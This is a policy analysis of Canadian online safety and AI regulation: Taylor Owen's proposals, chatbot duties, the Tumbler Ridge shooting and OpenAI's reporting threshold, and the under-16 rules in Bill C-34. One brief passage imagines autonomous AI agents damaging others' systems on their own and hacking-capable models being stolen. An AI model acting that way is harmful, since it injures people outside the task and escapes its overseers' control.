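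The Online Harms Act was part of Bill C-63. Bill C-27 contained the Consumer Privacy Protection Act and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a general law aimed at AI systems that had a high impact because people used them in sensitive settings. Both bills died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Canada’s AI task force is split* that AIDA had drawn criticism for a lack of consultation, and that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested he will not revive it wholesale.

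Owen argues for reusing the other two laws mainly because it would be faster. Officials had already drafted and consulted on them, and he told the committee that both had cross-party support. He thinks most objections to C-63 concerned its criminal law and hate speech provisions, which the government agreed in December 2024 to separate from the online safety rules. He also doubts that one regulator could cover every use of AI, and expects health, finance and consumer products to need different bodies. He does not rule out a general AI law later if these measures fall short.

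Owen had asked only that the Privacy Commissioner and the new Digital Safety Commission share data and work together. But in June 2026 the government introduced a privacy bill that would move enforcement against private companies from the Commissioner to the Commission. Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, believes no peer country has done this and expects it to damage Canada's standing on privacy.

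### Why chatbots need their own duties

C-63 did not cover AI chatbots. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged Solomon and the culture minister, Marc Miller, to add them at once, pointing out that chatbots expose users to many of the same risks as social media while their makers disclose even less. In January, people had used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and children without consent. Regulators in Europe and Asia opened investigations. Canada's Privacy Commissioner could investigate the use of personal information, but the country had no online safety regulator.

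In June, Owen (2026) explained in *Four things to watch out for in the Digital Safety Act* why the rules for social media would not transfer directly to chatbots. He writes that social media causes harm mostly by distributing existing content to people it should not reach, whereas a chatbot generates the content itself, in a private exchange that can imitate intimacy. Regulators therefore need different information. A social media company can report what it removed and how it tuned its recommendations, but a chatbot company should report what it tested before release, how often the model failed and what happened when a conversation became dangerous.

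The design rules would also differ. The concerns for minors include autoplay and infinite scroll on feeds, while for chatbots they include simulated romance, how much the system remembers between sessions, and whether it ends the conversation and directs a distressed child to help. Owen would also apply the chatbot rules to chatbots inside other products, such as Meta AI or Grok on X. The two kinds of harm can overlap, as with Grok, when a chatbot generates an abusive image that a platform then distributes.

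Owen proposes to "regulate the harness, not the model" in response to the fear that such rules would hold back a young technology. The model is the trained system that produces text or images. Developers use "harness" for the software around it, such as the interface, memory, filters and connections to other tools, but Owen uses it more loosely for the consumer product. The duties he proposes would apply to companies that offer chatbots to the public, and only for a defined set of serious harms: suicide and self-harm, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and credible threats of violence. They would not apply to research or model development.

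This line helps decide who has to comply, but it does not separate the two technically. A company whose chatbot encourages self-harm can add a filter, or it may have to retrain the model. Several of Owen's own proposals concern the model itself. His January report calls for disclosure of training data and for "updating of models" as part of removing the worst content, and his June commentary asks for the results of tests before release. The slogan would be more accurate if it said that the law should judge the product and let the company decide what to change.

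### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Solomon that an automated system had detected the account and people had then reviewed it. The reviewers did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required before contacting the police. The attacker also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

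The chats remain secret. British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California, alleging that reviewers recommended telling the police but company leaders refused. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reported that the company had refused the province's request for the records and that no court had tested the allegations. Victims and families have also sued. Some allege that public relations officials overrode the safety team, which OpenAI disputes, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

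According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article, OpenAI broke no Canadian law by staying silent, whatever the courts decide about negligence. Owen and Hayes use the case to argue for five duties.

Under a transparency duty, OpenAI would have had to tell a regulator how it flagged conversations, who reviewed them and when it contacted police in another country. Such disclosure has almost no effect on users' privacy. The regulator could have challenged the threshold for contacting police before OpenAI applied it to this account. It might equally have approved the threshold, since requiring credible and imminent danger sounds reasonable without hindsight. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the same account to police.

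A mandatory risk assessment would probably have added less. OpenAI already knew that people might use ChatGPT to plan violence and had a policy, a detection system and reviewers for this. A published mitigation plan looks more useful, because a regulator could have demanded evidence that banned users stayed out. But a company has to keep more identifying data, possibly about everyone who signs up, to recognise people who return under a new name.

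Age-appropriate design might have applied if the attacker was still a minor in June 2025 and OpenAI knew it. A crisis protocol could have made ChatGPT stop the conversation and direct her to help, though nobody outside the case knows how ChatGPT responded. A helpline number may not have made much difference, since police had already visited her home several times over her mental health and taken her to hospital for assessment, as DW reported.

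The fifth duty, enforcement, depends on the other four, which mostly regulate procedure. OpenAI could have disclosed its threshold, followed it carefully, recorded the decision and faced no penalty, all without notifying the police.

In his June commentary, Owen proposes that mandated safety protocols replace companies' internal thresholds for serious harms, including credible threats of violence. Such protocols could have changed the decision. However, he and Hayes had warned in February against relying on mandatory reports to police, which would require companies to monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that fits poorly with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. A protocol that requires a company to call the police above a set threshold would also be a mandatory reporting rule. Owen leaves this problem, the hardest the case raises, for the regulator to work out.

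He also wants companies to tell the regulator when their systems flagged something and when they chose not to act, without passing on what users wrote. The regulator could then spot a company that rarely acted on its own warnings, but it could not use these reports to identify a dangerous individual.

Others would openly accept a reporting rule. Giansante (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, compares AI companies to banks, which must report suspicious transactions, and to health professionals, who must report patients they believe pose a serious threat. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, fears that low reporting thresholds would send police to innocent people's homes and that the same rule would spread to email, text messages and stored documents. He prefers published standards for escalation and yearly totals of reports to police.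 He also separates rules about what a chatbot produces from rules about what its users say. Owen's contrast between distribution and generation does not capture this difference. The reviewers in this case were assessing a user's apparent intentions. However, Michigan Public (2026) reported that the families allege the model GPT-4o itself played a crucial role, which the public cannot judge without the chats.

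It is also uncertain what police would have done with a referral. They had seized guns from the family home about two years earlier, but the family got them back through a court petition. Police had never seized the two guns they believe she used, according to Global News (2026). British Columbia's claim that one phone call could have prevented the attack may be right, but nobody has yet shown that it is. A coroner's inquest will examine AI's role, along with weapons and mental health services, as JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reported.

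The duties Owen proposes would have let Canada see OpenAI's rules before the attack and given it some power to change them. That is a good reason to adopt the duties, but it doesn't show that they would have prevented the shooting.

### Risks outside the consumer product

A law about consumer chatbots leaves out many AI risks. A developer might train a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems and use it internally for months before any consumer sees it. Someone might steal that model. A criminal could run a freely downloadable model on private machines, with no company providing the service. An autonomous agent that a business uses to manage its software could damage someone else's systems without interacting with the public. Even when a consumer uses an agent, Owen's June list of harms would not cover most of the damage the agent could do by acting on its own.

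Owen has said little about these risks. When the Bloc Québécois MP Maxime Blanchette-Joncas asked him about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, he replied that he knew of no mechanism designed for it. He thought some form of emergency blocking might be possible, but said this was not his expertise. He told the Standing Committee on Science and Research that such risks should be treated as "fundamentally different" from those an online harms law can handle.

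At the same hearing, Owen said he believed AI was about to upend people's lives and democracy. If he is right, rules for consumer chatbots are a small part of what Canada needs. He does call his measures a bare minimum, and it is reasonable for a scholar of media and platforms to stay within his field. His January report was slightly broader. It cited the European Union's rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and it recommended that companies assess risks before release as well as after. The principle he adopted in June probably makes a bill easier to pass, but it excludes AI development altogether.

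### Other advice and the national strategy

Other members of the task force addressed some of the risks that Owen's proposals omit. Shelly Bruce, a former head of Canada's signals intelligence agency, wanted minimum security terms for firms that run large or widely used models, with independent assessments and mandatory reports of critical incidents and near misses. Adeyemi wanted bans on certain uses, such as real-time biometric surveillance, and a new commission focused on equity.

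Most of the industry members wanted less regulation than Owen did. Benjamin Bergen, then president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, argued that it was too late for Canada to shape the most advanced models and too early to regulate applications that did not yet exist. Daniel Debow of the advocacy group Build Canada advised against any new regulations. Pineau agreed with Owen that Canada should start from existing frameworks, but she meant laws already in force, applied sector by sector with help from a central coordinating unit. Hemmadi described a split between industry groups that favoured light regulation and academics who wanted legislation now.

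The government published its strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. It announced no general AI law, as Fasken's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) noted, and promised separate laws on privacy and online safety. The Prime Minister's Office (2026) confirmed that the safety rules would protect chatbot users as well as people on social media. Owen had recommended this general approach, though others had recommended parts of it too. The strategy also includes work on watermarks for AI-generated content, which Owen had also recommended. Its certification programme for trustworthy AI products resembles the voluntary trust label that task force member Olivier Blais proposed.

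In Osman (2026), *AI strategy includes few measures to head off harms, critics warn*, Owen called Canada's national AI strategy "an AI adoption strategy" and contrasted its vague protections with its precise plans for computing power. ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* supports his criticism, since it sets a target of raising the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034 but gives no date for either promised law. Josh Tabish of the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group, responded that good rules take time. The government tabled Bill C-34, its online safety bill, six days later and introduced the privacy bill soon afterwards, so the complaint about missing detail was soon out of date.

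For the most advanced systems, the government promised $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which will evaluate models, and said it would work with the companies that build them. It did not announce any power to make companies submit models for testing. Owen's objection to voluntary commitments applies to these systems as much as to chatbots, but his proposals would not make commitments about them binding.

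## Bill C-34 and the dispute over Owen's approach

Owen has sat on the federal expert panel on online safety under both the current government and the last one. The current government reconvened the panel from March to May 2026 to advise on new issues, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. On 8 June, two days before the government tabled the bill, Owen published four tests for the legislation. He wanted it to keep the structure of Bill C-63, pause under-16s' access to social media instead of banning it, set separate duties for chatbots, and create an independent regulator with enough technical skill to check companies' claims.

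Bill C-34 handles structure and chatbots well. Its form resembles that of the pause Owen proposed, but it leaves out the conditions for lifting the pause. Owen also thought the regulator's design still needed work.

### What the bill keeps from C-63

Owen wanted to reuse Part 1 of C-63 both to save time and to align Canadian duties with those in Britain, the European Union and Australia. The same few companies operate in all these jurisdictions and can exploit differences between their rules.

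The new bill covers the same seven categories of harmful content as C-63, as the law firm Blakes notes in *Canada's Digital Safety Act*. They are child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, content that induces a child to self-harm, bullying of a child, hatred, incitement to violence, and terrorism or violent extremism. Matheson (2026) writes in *Canada Is Not Banning Teenagers from Social Media* that the government left out the criminal law provisions that civil liberties groups had opposed in C-63.

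*Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), as tabled in June, would require social media companies to take adequate measures to reduce users' exposure to this content. The Digital Safety Commission would judge adequacy by how well the measures work, the size of the service, the company's resources and whether the measures discriminate. Companies would have to block only child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images outright, normally within 24 hours.

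The bill exempts private messaging on social media, so it does not address incitement in private groups, one of the problems Owen described to legislators in 2019. It also omits the separate ombudsperson he had recommended in January. Instead, the Commission would support users and advocate for the public interest while regulating the companies.

None of this shows that any provision is in the bill because of Owen. Much of what he recommended was already in C-63 or in foreign laws, and others were asking for the same things. In June the House of Commons heritage committee recommended a duty of care, an independent regulator with financial penalties, safety by design and coverage of chatbots, as Geist (2026) recounts in *The Wrong Ban*. It also recommended a ban on targeted advertising to children but stopped short of a ban on under-16 accounts. The government instead chose to ban the accounts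 and not the advertising. Owen's June list of design conditions does not mention advertising either, although he has long traced harmful design to the advertising business.

### How the under-16 restriction would work

Owen calls his alternative to a ban a moratorium. He argues that it would require platforms to improve their design before they could have young users, while a ban would require nothing of them. He made a similar point about the bill on CBC radio the day after the government tabled it. According to McGill's *Taylor Owen on the Safe Social Media Act and AI Chatbots* (2026), he described the bill's restriction as a deliberate choice to avoid a permanent ban, because "a ban assumes that these products can never be made safe."

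Under Bill C-34, cabinet would name the social media services that the age limit covers. Those services would have to verify or estimate users' ages and prevent anyone under 16 from having an account. The limit applies to accounts, so children under 16 could still see whatever a service shows without a login.

A company could then apply to the Commission for an exemption. It would have to show that its service has "adequate safeguards" for children, and the Commission could attach conditions. Under-16s could return to each service once it was exempted. The exemption clause sets no deadline for a decision. The bill provides for a ministerial review of the minimum age, but *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) cites a Conservative MP's objection that restrictions described as temporary have no expiry date.

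The bill does not define adequate safeguards. Cabinet may set criteria and the Commission may publish guidelines, but neither has to. Owen, by contrast, wanted platforms to meet an age-appropriate design code, with no algorithmic amplification into minors' accounts and with autoplay, infinite scroll and streaks (rewards for using an app every day) turned off. Independent auditors would check the recommendation and age assurance systems.

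The exemption also leaves unclear what counts as adequate safeguards. Every regulated service, exempt or not, must already build in the child-protection features that the regulations require, so every company that obeys the law should qualify unless "adequate safeguards" means something more. If it does, companies do not yet know what. Geist (2026) reports in *Regulator First, Rules Later* that when an MP asked the culture minister, Marc Miller, what standards a platform would have to meet, he answered that a regulator should be in place to write the guidelines.

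Geist rejects the comparison of the ban to a pause. In testimony published as *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026), he told the heritage committee that the product stays on the market and that potentially tens of millions of Canadians would have to prove their age to use it. He would remove the ban. If MPs want an incentive for safer design, he suggests putting the standards in the Act and restricting younger users' access to a platform only if it fails to meet those standards.

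Geist and Owen both want young people's access to a platform to depend on its design, but they disagree about the default. Owen would keep young people out until the company proves its product safe, while Geist would let them in until the product fails an assessment. Owen's default puts more pressure on companies that value under-16 accounts enough to redesign for them, but a company that earns little from younger teenagers might accept the restriction and leave its product unchanged.

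### Age checks and the experience abroad

Evidence Owen cites shows that the age limit would be hard to apply. In Australia's age assurance trial, the best face-scanning systems misjudged age by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average. Accuracy fell near the age threshold and for women and non-white users. A system with errors that large cannot reliably tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old.

Platforms can deal with this by requiring a second check for anyone who looks close to the age limit. Geist told the committee that, according to Britain's regulator, the threshold for a further check would probably have to be above 18, so many young adults would have to show identity documents. The policy blog MediaPolicy.ca, in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), expects platforms to approve most adults based on their search and posting history, without a face scan. Platforms would still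 be using personal data to assess their age.

Owen set several conditions for making age checks acceptable. The bill's age-limit clauses meet few of them:

| Owen's condition | Bill C-34 |
|---|---|
| Protect young people's data in privacy law before or alongside the Act | The government introduced a companion privacy bill, C-36, but the age-limit clauses do not depend on it |
| Prohibit photo-ID uploads as a condition of age checks | No prohibition, though regulations could add one |
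| Separate the age checker from the platform wherever possible | No such requirement, though regulations could add one |
| Avoid broad exceptions for parental consent | No exception for parental consent |
| Exempt crisis lines, mental health services and Indigenous cultural platforms | No named exemptions, though cabinet could leave these services off its list |

The bill does add useful protections of its own. Companies would have to protect the information they collect, use it only to check age, and destroy it afterwards. Geist (2026), in *The Missing Charter Statement*, describes C-36 as working in partnership with C-34, so Parliament may yet meet Owen's first condition. Geist also warns that many age-checking companies are foreign and that C-34 does not require Canadians' documents and face scans to stay in the country.

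Owen's conditions leave few workable ways to check age. If face scans are too inaccurate and platforms may not demand photo ID, Canada would have to rely largely on systems like the one in the European Union's blueprint, which he cites. That system uses zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic proofs that let people show they are over a given age without revealing who they are. Before the age limit took effect, Canada would need a trusted body to issue these proofs and platforms willing to accept them.

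Australia's results so far are discouraging. Its ban took effect in December 2025, and platforms removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks. But in *OpenMedia to CHPC*, an account of testimony by the digital rights group OpenMedia, Schuler says studies have found that 70% to 85% of under-16s there are still on social media. Schuler adds that teenagers' daily use rises above its earlier level once they turn 16. The account figure and the studies can both be right, since one person may have several accounts and can open new ones. The number of accounts removed or restricted is therefore a poor measure of how many children have stopped using social media.

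These findings weaken the case for a simple ban more than the case for a conditional one, but Owen's version also needs age checks that work. If most 14-year-olds can keep their accounts anyway, a company loses little by staying under the restriction and has less reason to redesign its product.

Courts may also intervene. In June, Owen noted that Reddit and two teenagers were challenging the Australian law on constitutional grounds. In August, France's Constitutional Council struck down the core of a similar law, partly because it gave parents no say. The ruling is awkward for Owen, who advised against broad parental exceptions. He argued that American children had easily evaded such rules and that the rules were hardest on children in unsafe homes. His reasons are good, but a law that gives parents no role may be harder to defend in court.

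The French ruling does not bind Canadian courts, which would ask, among other things, whether the government could have achieved its aim while restricting a Charter right less. Geist (2026), in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill*, argues that the government's own Charter statement points to less restrictive alternatives and so undermines the ban. Owen expects a conditional restriction to be more defensible because it targets harmful features instead of a young person's right to be online, though that argument would be stronger if the bill named the features.

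### A restriction before the regulator is ready

The timing could defeat the purpose of the pause. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary advised the heritage committee to delay the age limit until the Commission can review companies' safety plans and grant exemptions, according to MediaPolicy.ca. In the House, Conservative MP Jacob Mantle cited government estimates that appointing the regulator and having it issue rules or guidance would take 12 to 18 months or more.

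Owen gave a longer estimate, writing that the regulator might be two or three years from functioning. He used the delay to argue for the moratorium, since parents could fairly ask for something in the meantime. Laidlaw's point therefore counts against Owen's design as well as the government's. If the restriction began at once and the regulator took three years, a 13-year-old would turn 16 before any platform could win an exemption, and for that whole period the moratorium would work like the ban Owen criticises. Some companies might redesign early, but they would have to guess the standard.

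Waiting for the regulator would preserve the incentive but leave parents without the interim restriction Owen wanted for them. One solution would be to put his design conditions in the Act. Companies could turn off autoplay and infinite scroll immediately, and independent auditors could confirm this while the Commission was hiring. Owen instead left the obligations to the regulator, and he does not explain in his June commentary what a company should do if it is ready to prove its product safe before anyone can assess the proof.

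Under the bill, the age limit applies only to services that cabinet names, so cabinet could wait to name them until the Commission is ready. If it does not wait, the privacy protections will have the same problem as the exemptions, because the Commission is also supposed to decide whether companies' age checks are effective and protect personal information.

### Separate duties for chatbots

The bill is closest to Owen's advice in its treatment of chatbots. It covers them in a separate division, with different duties from those for social media. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a company would have to reduce the risk that its chatbot produces harmful content, poses as a human or a licensed professional, manipulates users to keep them engaged, or encourages them to hurt themselves or others. If a user expressed suicidal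 thoughts or an intention to hurt someone, the service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to immediate human help.

These duties, like those Owen proposed, apply to the companies that operate chatbot services. Whether a service is covered would depend on its number of users, though cabinet could add a smaller service if it posed a significant risk of harm. The under-16 account limit would not apply to chatbots. The bill leaves children's design features to regulations, so it is too early to tell whether chatbots will face the limits on simulated romance and memory that Owen suggested.

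On reports to police, the issue that Tumbler Ridge raised, Bill C-34 would require the Commission to publish guidelines on when a service should notify the RCMP, the federal police, about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than the credible and imminent planning that OpenAI had looked for. But because the bill would provide guidance rather than impose a duty to report, a company could decline to report without breaking that part of the law. This avoids some of the Charter problems that Owen and Hayes raised about mandatory reports.

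### What kind of regulator?

Owen wanted a standalone body that could test a platform's claims about its own systems. A cost estimate for C-63 was based on about 330 staff at full size. He would treat that as a minimum, but he was more concerned about whom the regulator could hire. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, hired about 350 people for online safety, including some from senior jobs at Meta, Microsoft and Google. Owen doubted that normal federal job grades and salaries would attract such people. He suggested letting the Commission hire outside those grades and salaries, perhaps on the model of the Bank of Canada, and opening offices across the country.

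He also wanted the regulator to move faster than most of government, though he accepted that good regulation sometimes has to slow companies down.

The Commission would have the power to inspect companies, hold hearings, issue compliance orders and impose fines. According to McGill's summary of Owen's radio interview, the fines could reach 3% of global revenue. Owen welcomed the fines and audit powers but said the Commission was not yet designed for the technical work it would have to do.

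The bill's provisions on access to information are closer to what he asked for. He wanted vetted independent researchers to have access to company data, as EU law allows. The bill provides for accreditation and for orders that give access to companies' electronic data. Social media companies would also have to file digital safety plans summarising any research they had done on harmful content or on designs that risk serious psychological or physical harm. This could reveal internal studies that companies now keep private. However, companies could remove trade secrets and confidential business information from the public version, so the Commission might learn much more than the public.

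OpenMedia objects that the Commission would have less structural independence than the Privacy Commissioner and less financial independence than the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, the CRTC. Its executive director, Matt Hatfield, asked MPs to let all parties vet nominees, require a full quorum of commissioners before the Commission can act, and have a parliamentary committee review its most important regulations every year. These checks would make the Commission slower to start, and Owen wants speed. But they seem worth some delay for a body with influence over what people can say online, and Owen's defence of friction in regulation would support them.

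More broadly, Geist complains that Parliament would be approving a law without knowing what it does. He counts 50 key decisions that the bill doesn't make, leaving 19 to cabinet and 31 to the Commission. They include which platforms the law covers, which age checks are acceptable and what earns an exemption. In the House debate, one MP defended leaving them for later by claiming that a bill settling all the issues would run to 1,500 pages.

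Owen's June commentary contains a partial reply. He thinks detailed obligations are the regulator's job, and he wanted Parliament to create powers over chatbot data and let the regulator work out how to use them. That is reasonable for technical rules that may need to change every year, but it is a weaker defence of the exemption, because the conditions for restoring access determine whether the restriction is a pause or a ban. Laidlaw proposed a modest amendment requiring safety plans to address addictive design, recommender systems, content moderation and interactive safeguards. Companies would then know in advance which subjects their plans must cover, and the Commission could still write the technical standards.

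### Expression and the committee hearings

Owen testified before the heritage committee in the autumn. In an exchange with Conservative MPs about online hate, he asked, according to MediaPolicy.ca, "do I have a Charter right to receive amplified information?"

The Conservatives want to replace the bill's definition of hate with the stricter standard in criminal law. The bill requires companies to reduce users' exposure to hateful posts but not to remove them. A company could reduce exposure by no longer recommending the posts. Owen's question is a good answer to anyone who treats a recommendation as a right, because people can still publish posts that a platform declines to promote.

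But a company worried about large fines may find it safer to delete lawful posts than to argue with the regulator over how widely it spread them. Owen's question does not address this. The bill does not require companies to take measures that unreasonably or disproportionately limit expression, but they could still choose to. OpenMedia therefore wants companies to assess how their safety measures affect users' expression and privacy, and wants the Commission to give written reasons when it makes the same assessment. This would suit Owen's approach, since he already asks companies to assess the risks their designs create, and excessive removal is one of those risks.

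OpenMedia also argues that the government added bans and age checks that its own expert panel never recommended. Owen was on that panel and supports a conditional restriction, but his view is not necessarily the panel's.

On 5 December 2026 the bill was still before the heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year. Miller has repeatedly said he is open to changes and has shown interest in adding large gaming platforms such as Roblox. The Liberals have a majority, so opposition amendments will need his support. To become law, the bill must then return from committee to the House for a final vote and also get the Senate's approval.
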